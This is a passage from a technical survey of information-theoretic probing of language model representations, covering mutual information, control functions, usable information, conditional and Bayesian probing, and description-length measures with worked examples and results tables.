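- Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at 16 bits, or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.
- Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found no collisions. The two results are compatible, since a network with coarse weights can still put out finely graded vectors, while rounding the vectors themselves merges close neighbours.
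- Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, looked at unusual inputs. They gave Gemma 7B, a model of 2024, two strings of ones, one of them a digit longer. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors was near the limit of machine precision.

Rare collisions hardly affect the theorem. If a share $\varepsilon$ of words have vectors that another input also produces, the vectors lose at most $\varepsilon \log_2 k$ bits about a property with $k$ values. With 16 tags and one such word in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.004 bits. The assumption is therefore good enough for ordinary sentences, and its consequences hold for current models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output, by which even the next-token probabilities would identify the prompt.

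The result also applies to random starting weights. GPT-2 with random weights therefore holds as much information about parts of speech as trained GPT-2, so mutual information does not distinguish the two models, even though Li, Cotterell and Sachan's probes did far better on the trained one.

### Control functions and gain

To get a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues change the representation instead of the labels. They call any function $c$ of the vector a control function, and define the gain as the information that is lost when $c(R)$ replaces $R$:

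$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

By the splitting rule above, the gain equals $I(T;R\mid c(R))$, the information about $T$ that the vector adds to the baseline, so it cannot be negative.

The control functions remove the context from each word's vector. Since each vector identifies its word, some function turns the vector for "blind" in "greed can blind love" into the word "blind" alone. A lookup table then gives that word the same vector in every sentence. If a text used "blind" equally often as a verb and as an adjective, the word alone would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about its part of speech. The sentence would remove that uncertainty, so the gain would be 1 bit. For "greed", which is always a noun, the gain would be zero.

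*Beyond Decodability* (2026) still raises the worry that probes for grammatical categories may rely mainly on word identity, and this baseline addresses it. But the theorem applies to the gain as much as to the mutual information. A perfect estimate of the gain would equal $I(T;S\mid W)$, the information about $T$ that the sentence $S$ adds to the word $W$. That quantity is a property of the language, so a perfect estimate would reveal nothing about the network.

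### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a 2018 model, on treebanks in eleven languages. One baseline was fastText, a set of word vectors trained on large amounts of text. The other, "one-hot", started with a random vector for each word and trained it along with the probe. The table gives the results for fastText in bits, with small discrepancies from rounding. The last column covers dependency labels, where the probe receives the vectors of a word and its head and predicts the relation between them.

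| Language | Training words | $H(T)$, part of speech | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
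| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain given BERT's vectors and 0.39 given fastText's, which contain no context. The estimated gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues infer that parts of speech depend mostly on the word itself and are a poor test of what context adds. Dependency labels rely more on context, and their gain was positive in every language. In English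 it was 0.55 of 4.48 bits, about 12%, the largest share in the study.

Six of the gains for part of speech are negative, which is impossible for the true gain. An experiment compares two cross-entropies, each of which includes a probe's error:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$ is the average error of the probe that reads BERT's vectors, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{baseline}}$ is that of the probe that reads the baseline. The estimate falls below zero when $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$ exceeds $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{baseline}}$ by more than the true gain. In Turkish the estimate is −0.13, so at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits left given BERT are probe error rather than real ambiguity. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data. Treebank size can't be the whole explanation, though, since Marathi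 has the smallest treebank and a positive gain.

The one-hot baseline shows how much estimation errors matter. BERT's gain over this baseline for part of speech is positive in every language, from 0.22 bits in Urdu to 0.99 in Tamil. In English the gain is 0.41 bits, compared with 0.16 over fastText. The true gain must be the same over both baselines, because both identify the word and so hold the same information about its tag. The estimates differ by 0.25 bits because a probe can learn more easily from fastText's vectors. For example, a probe has no way to learn what a one-hot vector indicates if the word did not occur in its training data. The figures therefore depend heavily on how easy the information is to learn, although the study set out to measure the information itself.

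*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes another weakness of training separate probes for the two representations. A deeper layer may add information about context but make the word's identity harder to read, which lowers the layer's score when the two probes are compared. Giving one probe both sets of vectors avoids this problem. With this method, deeper layers added more than the separate comparisons had suggested.

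### Can the two sources of a low loss be separated?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They rearrange the same terms:

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

$H(T)$ is the same for every representation and every probe, so a low loss can mean that the vectors contain a lot of information, that the probe has learned the task well, or both. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two is valid.

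The formula separates the two sources, but researchers can't do so in practice, because calculating the probe's error would require the true probabilities. A good probe can't make up for missing information, because the loss never falls below $H(T) - I(T;R)$. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that a low loss proves the information is there. Zhu and Rudzicz's point matters more when a researcher compares two representations, because the one with the higher loss may hold less information, or its information may just be harder to learn.

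Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity in accuracy, but it can also be expressed as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real one. Applying the formula to both losses gives

$$H_q^{\text{control}} - H_q^{\text{real}} = I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \text{constant}.$$

The estimated gain has the same form, with the error on the baseline replacing the error on the control task. The derivation treats the control labels as independent of the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's design, however, the word determines its label, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label. The relevant terms still add up to a constant, so the result still holds.

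Even if the formulas match, one side recommends restricted probes and the other the strongest available because they choose their probes differently. Selectivity uses the same kind of probe for both tasks, so a probe that is bad at the control task has a large $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ and looks better as a result. Pimentel and colleagues look for the best probe separately for the representation and the baseline, which keeps both errors small.

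Zhu and Rudzicz tested the agreement on multilingual BERT by training probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranking them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They report that the criteria "highly agree" because these values are comparable to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. Those correlations are also close to zero, so the experiment does little to show that the two criteria would pick the same probes.

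### Information about a whole graph

So far the property has been a label for one word or one pair of words. *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) estimates how much information word vectors hold about a sentence's entire graph, such as its dependency tree. A classifier can't choose a graph from a short list of labels, so the method first converts the graph into vectors. The DeepWalk algorithm takes random walks along the graph's edges and gives each node a vector from which its neighbours can be predicted.

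A small neural network $F$ then estimates the mutual information between the word vectors $X$ and the node vectors $Z$. It receives pairs of vectors, some from the same word and some paired at random, and training maximises the right-hand side of

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[F] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{F}\big].$$

Different kinds of graph have different entropies, so Hou and Sachan rescale the estimate. They set the value for random noise $N$ to 0 and the value for the node vectors themselves to 1:

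$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{\hat I(X;Z) - \hat I(N;Z)}{\hat I(Z;Z) - \hat I(N;Z)}.$$

They applied the method to BERT-base and BERT-large, using dependency trees for syntax and Abstract Meaning Representation graphs for meaning. The scores for syntax were high but declined in the upper layers, especially in BERT-large. The scores for meaning were lower and roughly the same in all layers. Word vectors without context scored lower than BERT on syntax but about the same on meaning. BERT dates from 2018, but probes also find syntax in newer models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

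In a variant called Worm's Eye, Hou and Sachan added noise to the node vectors of one kind of word or relation and measured how much the mutual information estimate fell. In BERT-base, the estimate fell more for singular proper nouns than for plural nouns, and less for subjects than for the four other relations they tested.

Hou and Sachan consider this approach more reliable than accuracy, because the accuracy of ordinary probes on the same graphs depended mainly on how many layers the probe had. Their own estimator is also a trained network, and they recommend giving it two layers. A deeper one could tighten the bound but is harder to train. They see no need for held-out data because they aren't testing predictions, but a network that memorises its training pairs can raise the estimate above the true value. The ceiling, $\hat I(Z;Z)$, is also somewhat arbitrary. A continuous vector holds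 unlimited information about itself, so they add a little noise to keep the ceiling finite, and the amount of noise affects the score.

By the equal-information theorem, if every layer of BERT preserves the sentence, every layer holds the same information about its tree. The true score then can't decline in the upper layers, so the measured decline must come from the estimator, presumably because the tree is harder to recover from those layers. That difficulty may be a real property of BERT, even though no information is lost.

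### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues saw the same limit in their own results. They concede that Hewitt and Liang's work allows another interpretation, in which BERT makes a sentence's syntax easier to extract without adding any. They regard the negative gains and BERT's modest advantage on dependency labels as signs that researchers need a formal definition of ease of extraction.

The work on injectivity leads to the same point. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovering a text from its vectors has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Mutual information does not measure how hard that computation is, or how hard it is to learn. Pimentel and colleagues note that if each word had a random vector, a probe would need training data containing every word in the vocabulary, which is impossible for a language that keeps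 gaining new words.

The number of layers in a probe is not a good measure of difficulty either, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range if the layer is wide enough. Later definitions therefore specify who is reading the vectors. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists, among others, a Bayesian version of mutual information that accounts for the reader's background knowledge and limited data. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction, a theory of usable information for readers with limited computing power. They did not attempt a definition themselves, but urged researchers to study ease of extraction instead of probe size or quantity of information.

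## How is information measured for an observer with limited means?

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the reader part of the definition of information. It illustrates the need for this with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else learns almost nothing from them.

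### Fixing a family of predictors

The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, which are the probes that the reader may use. A predictor $f$ turns a vector $r$ into probabilities $f[r](t)$ for the values of the property. It also gives probabilities $f[\varnothing](t)$ when it receives no vector. The definition compares the lowest losses that the family can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, without the vector and with it:

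$$H_{\mathcal V}(T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](t)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big].$$

Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. For every forecast that some predictor in the family makes, the family must also contain a predictor that makes the same forecast whatever the input. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights on the vector to zero and using only its constant term. Access to the vector therefore can't make the family's best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative.

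If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, it contains the true probabilities $p(t\mid r)$. The two losses are then the ordinary entropies, and usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family with a best predictor $f^*$, the shortfall is the KL divergence of that predictor (provided the family can at least express how common each label is):

$$I(T;R)-I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f^*)\big].$$

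This divergence is the information that the observer cannot use, although someone estimating mutual information would treat it as an error to eliminate. A linear probe's lower bound on mutual information is therefore also an estimate of linearly usable information.

That estimate is still imperfect because training on a finite sample may not find the best probe in the family. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error for families whose losses are bounded. The upper bound is larger for richer families and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it.

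### How computation creates usable information

Two independent fair bits $a$ and $b$ show the difference between the two kinds of information. Let the label be $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The label has 1 bit of entropy and is determined by the pair, so the mutual information between the pair and the label is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score $z=w_a a+w_b b+c$ and turns it into a probability for the label 1. Its loss on one case is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is $z$ if the label is 1 and $-z$ if it is 0. Over the four equally likely cases the margins add up to zero, whatever the weights:

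$$-c+(c+w_b)+(c+w_a)-(c+w_a+w_b)=0.$$

The loss curve is convex, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, and that loss is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this minimum, and so does predicting without the vector. The linearly usable information is therefore 0.

A linear probe can do better than guessing on accuracy but worse on average loss. For example, with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3, it classifies three of the four cases correctly but is confidently wrong on the fourth. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is higher than the loss from guessing.

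Now suppose that a network adds the product $ab$ as a third coordinate:

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Label | $2a+2b-4ab-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is a linear function of the three coordinates, and its sign gives the label. Multiplying it by 5 leaves a loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger factors bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a linear probe can now use the full bit.

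The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ already determine $ab$. The data-processing inequality holds for mutual information because a reader without limits could do the multiplication itself. Computing the product does help a linear reader, which cannot multiply $a$ by $b$. Computation can create usable information only by performing a step that the family of probes cannot perform. For example, a linear transformation of the vectors creates no usable information for linear probes, since a linear probe after a linear map is still a linear probe.

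A deeper layer can thus hold more usable information than an earlier one, as Alain and Bengio's falling error rates suggested. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole datasets, but limits the observer's computing time instead of listing the predictors it may use. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. Classical theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because computation adds no information to the rules.

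### Conditional probing

Comparing separate probes for a layer and a baseline, as in the estimates of gain, can understate what the layer adds. In an extreme case, a layer might encode parts of speech only for words like "blind", whose tag depends on the sentence. Most words are not ambiguous, so the layer would score below context-free word vectors, even though it encodes information about ambiguous words that those vectors lack.

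Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. The first probe receives the baseline vector $B$ followed by zeros, and the second receives $B$ followed by the representation $R$. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

If the baseline in the XOR example is $a$ and $b$ and the representation is $ab$, separate linear probes would assign $ab$ 0.31 bits, which is all the product reveals on its own. Conditional probing assigns it 1 bit. The gain in mutual information would be zero.

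Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and took each network's own context-free word vectors as the baseline. For ELMo, a 2018 model with two layers above its word vectors, they obtained these results in bits:

| Property | Separate probes, layer 1 | Separate probes, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
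| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the second layer looks worse at syntax partly because word identity is harder to read there. The results support this for coarse parts of speech, where the difference between the layers falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For dependency labels it falls only from 0.18 to 0.13, so word identity does not explain most of the first layer's advantage for a linear probe. The first layer's sentiment score drops from 0.18 to 0.17. The true value cannot drop, because a probe with both inputs can always ignore the baseline, so differences of about 0.01 may be estimation error.

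Conditional probing changed the conclusion more for RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT from 2019. With separate probes, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors decays, while the information that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network. Information about dependency labels also varied less between layers than with separate probes, but the trends for named entities and sentiment did not change. Li and Subramani's results on inflection in newer models do not separate the contribution of context from that of the word.

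A conditional gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves to explain, so *How High Is 0.6?* divides it by the headroom.

### A reader who has to learn the task

Usable information describes the best probe in the family, regardless of how many labelled examples it takes to find that probe. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and leave the efficiency of learning out of their measure. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) focus on learning in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, and define ease of extraction as how much information a reader with limited knowledge of the task can get from the vectors.

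Their reader starts with a prior, which assigns a degree of belief to each possible rule for predicting the property. After $N$ labelled examples $\mathbf d_N$, Bayes' rule updates these beliefs, and the reader makes forecasts by averaging over the rules. Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid \mathbf d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid \mathbf d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,\mathbf d_N).$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. Suppose a reader of the XOR pairs tallies the labels seen with each of the four pairs, starting with an imaginary count of one for each label. Before the reader sees any examples, the pair provides 0 bits about the label. After one example of each pair, the reader gives the correct label a probability of 2/3, and the information is 0.42 bits. After ten of each, it is 0.87 bits, and it keeps rising towards 1. A reader whose prior allows only linear rules ends at 0 bits, however much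 training data it gets.

Pimentel and Cotterell prove that this holds generally, under some technical conditions. As the amount of data grows without limit, the measure approaches mutual information if the prior allows the true rule. Otherwise it approaches the usable information for the family of rules the prior allows.

With little data, Bayesian information can be negative. For example, a reader might initially believe that two independent fair coins match with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, the reader's expected loss in predicting the second is 1 bit. Seeing the first coin raises that loss to about 1.085 bits, so it provides about −0.085 bits of information.

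Pimentel and Cotterell measured the quantity at 50 sample sizes, from a single example to a full treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Averaging over all possible probe weights was not feasible, so they used the single most probable set. In practice this is ordinary training with weight decay. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all models of 2018 or 2019, with fastText and with a fixed random vector for each word:

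- For English parts of speech, the random vectors provided much less information than fastText at first, but slowly approached it. Their mutual information with the tag is the same, so only the speed of learning differs.
- For English dependency labels, the three contextual models provided negative information when examples were few, while fastText's was positive. With the full treebank, ALBERT provided the most.

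The best representation can therefore depend on how much labelled data the observer has. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks are another example. Small samples are probably still a problem with current models, whose vectors are often several times longer than BERT's.

### Does the choice of reader decide the answer?

Pimentel and Cotterell object that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary". Their own measure is open to a similar objection, because it depends on the choice of prior. They gave the probe's weights a broad prior, with a standard deviation of 10, and attributed the negative results partly to its weakness. A narrower prior might have prevented some of the overfitting.

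The XOR example shows how much the choice can matter, since the same pair holds 0 bits for a linear reader and 1 bit for a reader who can multiply. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A piece's colour is an XOR of whose piece it is and which colour is to move. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

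The same dependence appears when researchers ask whether two networks represent their inputs alike. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, made 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. They first allowed rotations and reflections, then added rescaling, and finally allowed any affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Every pair looked more similar each time the family of allowed maps grew. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of family a "crucial design freedom" because it lets researchers decide what similarity should mean for their application.

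That freedom is useful if there is a reason to prefer one reader. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component of the network that reads the vectors. To find out how much syntax an attention head could use, they built a probe like one. It scores each pair of words as

$$\alpha_{ij}=(K r_i)^{\top}(Q r_j),$$

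where training adjusts the matrices $K$ and $Q$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the probability of a dependency tree is proportional to the product of the weights on its edges.

They estimated that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits about its tree on average. The probe recovered 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, with $K=Q$, recovered at most 23 bits. The more restricted family would therefore have missed five bits of syntax that an attention head could use. Products of coordinates also help in the more recent Pythia models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) found that probes using such products beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a test of agreement between tokens, scored by how well the probes rank examples.

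Matching the probe to a component of the network makes the choice of family less arbitrary, but the researcher must still decide which component the question is about. The output layer is linear, an attention head multiplies vectors together, and an MLP can draw curved boundaries. All the remaining layers together form a deep network, and a probe with that much freedom would come close to measuring mutual information again. The family also contains every component of the same shape, while the trained component has one fixed set of weights. None of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees, so the 28.0 bits are information a head could use, and there is no evidence that any head uses it.

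Saurez, Lee and Har defend linear probes on similar grounds in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026). In a transformer, the output layer and the part of attention that copies content between tokens both read vectors through linear maps. Whatever passes through such a map must lie in the same directions in every context. But their theorem covers only features that are linearly readable by definition, so it can't show that a network has no others. They also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe of the same vectors reached about 20%. For that network, a linear family would miss most of the information the MLP uses.

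Lee and Kondor instead derive the family of probes from a symmetry. If two networks with linear output layers always produce the same scores, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible affine map, under mild conditions. A good family should therefore give the same result after any such change of coordinates. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that its possible scores form a finite-dimensional vector space. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products such as $ab$, which lets a probe solve XOR.

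This leaves only the degree to choose, but that conclusion depends heavily on how "shallow" is defined. A probe with one hidden layer of fixed width is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, because its first layer can compensate for the change. The theorem excludes it because the sum of two such probes generally needs a wider layer. The symmetry argument applies only to the final layer, a limit that Lee and colleagues also note in the main theoretical arguments for linear representations.

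### The families that recent studies use

Many current studies use linear tools without testing whether linearity holds. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025 and found that a substantial fraction of the work they reviewed invoked the hypothesis mainly to justify its methods. Other studies check whether a richer probe changes their conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which layers encode direction and angle.

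*Refit the Probe* uses linear probes because it later deletes directions from the vectors, and a linear probe identifies a direction to delete. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by at most 0.75 points at the layers where the information became readable, so a linear family was nearly sufficient for the main results. At one early layer the improvement was about 6 points, so the linear family was noticeably too small there.

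*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the difference between two families as a result. It reads each layer through the model's own output layer, first directly and then after a trained MLP has corrected the vectors. A large improvement means that the information is present but in a form the output layer can't use, and that adding a vector to steer the model's behaviour is unlikely to work.

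The family can also be an entire language model. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the T5-base model to look for shortcuts in datasets. In a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second, T5 could use 0.969 bits from the full text and 0.289 bits from just the words the two sentences share, which should reveal little about the label.

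In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) chose a family to represent actual readers, the AI agents that now select products for shoppers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict from an Etsy listing whether an agent would select the product. Listings written after ChatGPT's release held 0.143 bits more usable information about that decision than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, usable information changed little or not at all.

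## What does description length measure that accuracy does not?

Usable information does not measure how hard it is to find the best probe in a family. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that difficulty by measuring the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the representations. This number, called the description length or codelength, accounts for both the probe's errors and the probe itself.

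### How a probe compresses labels

Alice has $n$ representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels, she can always use a uniform code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label and $n\log_2 K$ bits in total.

A shared probe allows a shorter message. By a standard result of information theory, a label to which the probe gives probability $p(y\mid x)$ needs $-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$ bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/64 takes 6. The whole message then takes

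$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits, give or take one. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the dataset instead of averaged.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. If the bits needed to send it didn't count, Alice could train a huge probe to memorise every label, and the message would shrink to almost nothing. Voita and Titov therefore include those bits in the description length, and they calculate them in two ways.

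In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over possible weights. Sending every weight to the same precision would waste bits, since many weights hardly affect the predictions. Alice instead describes the weights by a distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

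$$L^{\text{var}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)}_{\text{weights}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{labels}},$$

and training chooses $\beta$ to minimise the sum. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Placing the weight at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01 costs 6.1 bits, while a standard deviation of 0.5 costs only 0.6. Voita and Titov use a different prior, which encourages training to remove whole units from the probe.

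The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train a probe on it. Because they follow the same procedure, they get the same probe, which Alice uses to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has everything. If the blocks end at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the codelength is

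$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

The probe that encodes each new block has not been trained on it, so memorising earlier labels shortens the code only if doing so helps predict later ones.

### Two representations with the same final loss

Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels in 8 classes and can choose between representations A and B. Encoding each of the first 100 labels takes 3 bits with either representation.

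| Labels | A, bits per label | A, total | B, bits per label | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.25 | 150 |
| All | | 650 | | 1,100 |

The last probes have the same loss, 0.25 bits per label, and could easily have the same accuracy. The code for B is still 450 bits longer, because a probe needs more examples before it can predict the labels from B.

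Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of an online code by subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe. If that probe's loss is an average of 0.25 bits per label over all 1,000 labels, the labels take 250 bits for either representation. The remaining 400 bits for A and 850 for B come from learning the probe.

Mutual information limits how far any code can compress. No code can use fewer bits per label, on average, than the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, so

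$$H(T)-\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{n}\;\le\;H(T)-H(T\mid R)=I(T;R).$$

If the eight classes are equally likely, $H(T)$ is 3 bits. The code saves 2.35 bits per label for A and 1.9 for B. Treated as averages, these savings are lower bounds on the mutual information, but the final loss gives a better bound of 2.75 bits for both. Codelength therefore estimates mutual information poorly. Voita and Titov regard high mutual information as necessary for good compression but not sufficient. If A and B both preserve their inputs, they hold the same information, and the extra 450 bits in B's code come entirely from the labels being harder to learn from B.

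### Random labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, a 2018 model, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| Layer | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control task | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
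| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control task | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task's random labels than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative. A likely reason is that a context-free vector for "blind" can't show whether the word is a verb or an adjective, while the word's random label is the same in every context. Yet the online code for the control task is 75% longer, because the probe reaches its higher accuracy only after learning each word's label separately.

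Part of this difference is built into the control task. Bob cannot know the random labels in advance, so Alice has to communicate each of them at least once, whatever the representation. For a text with 40,000 word types and random labels of 4 bits each, that would take 160 kilobits. Accuracy on held-out text does not count these bits. The minimum is the same at every layer, so the rise from 302 kilobits at layer 0 to 515 at layer 1 reflects a change in the representation. ELMo's contextual layers make the word harder to recognise.

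The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. At layer 0, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the control labels. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a small probe that kept its accuracy on the real task. Voita (2020) objects to such searches because settings tuned on one control task may not suit others. Voita and Titov see the earlier remedies as indirect versions of their own measure, since shrinking the probe limits the number of bits needed to describe its weights, and cutting its training data, as Zhang and Bowman did, reveals slow learning.

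Li and Subramani compared probes' accuracy on real and random labels in newer models, so their results don't show how many bits the probes needed.

### Untrained layers

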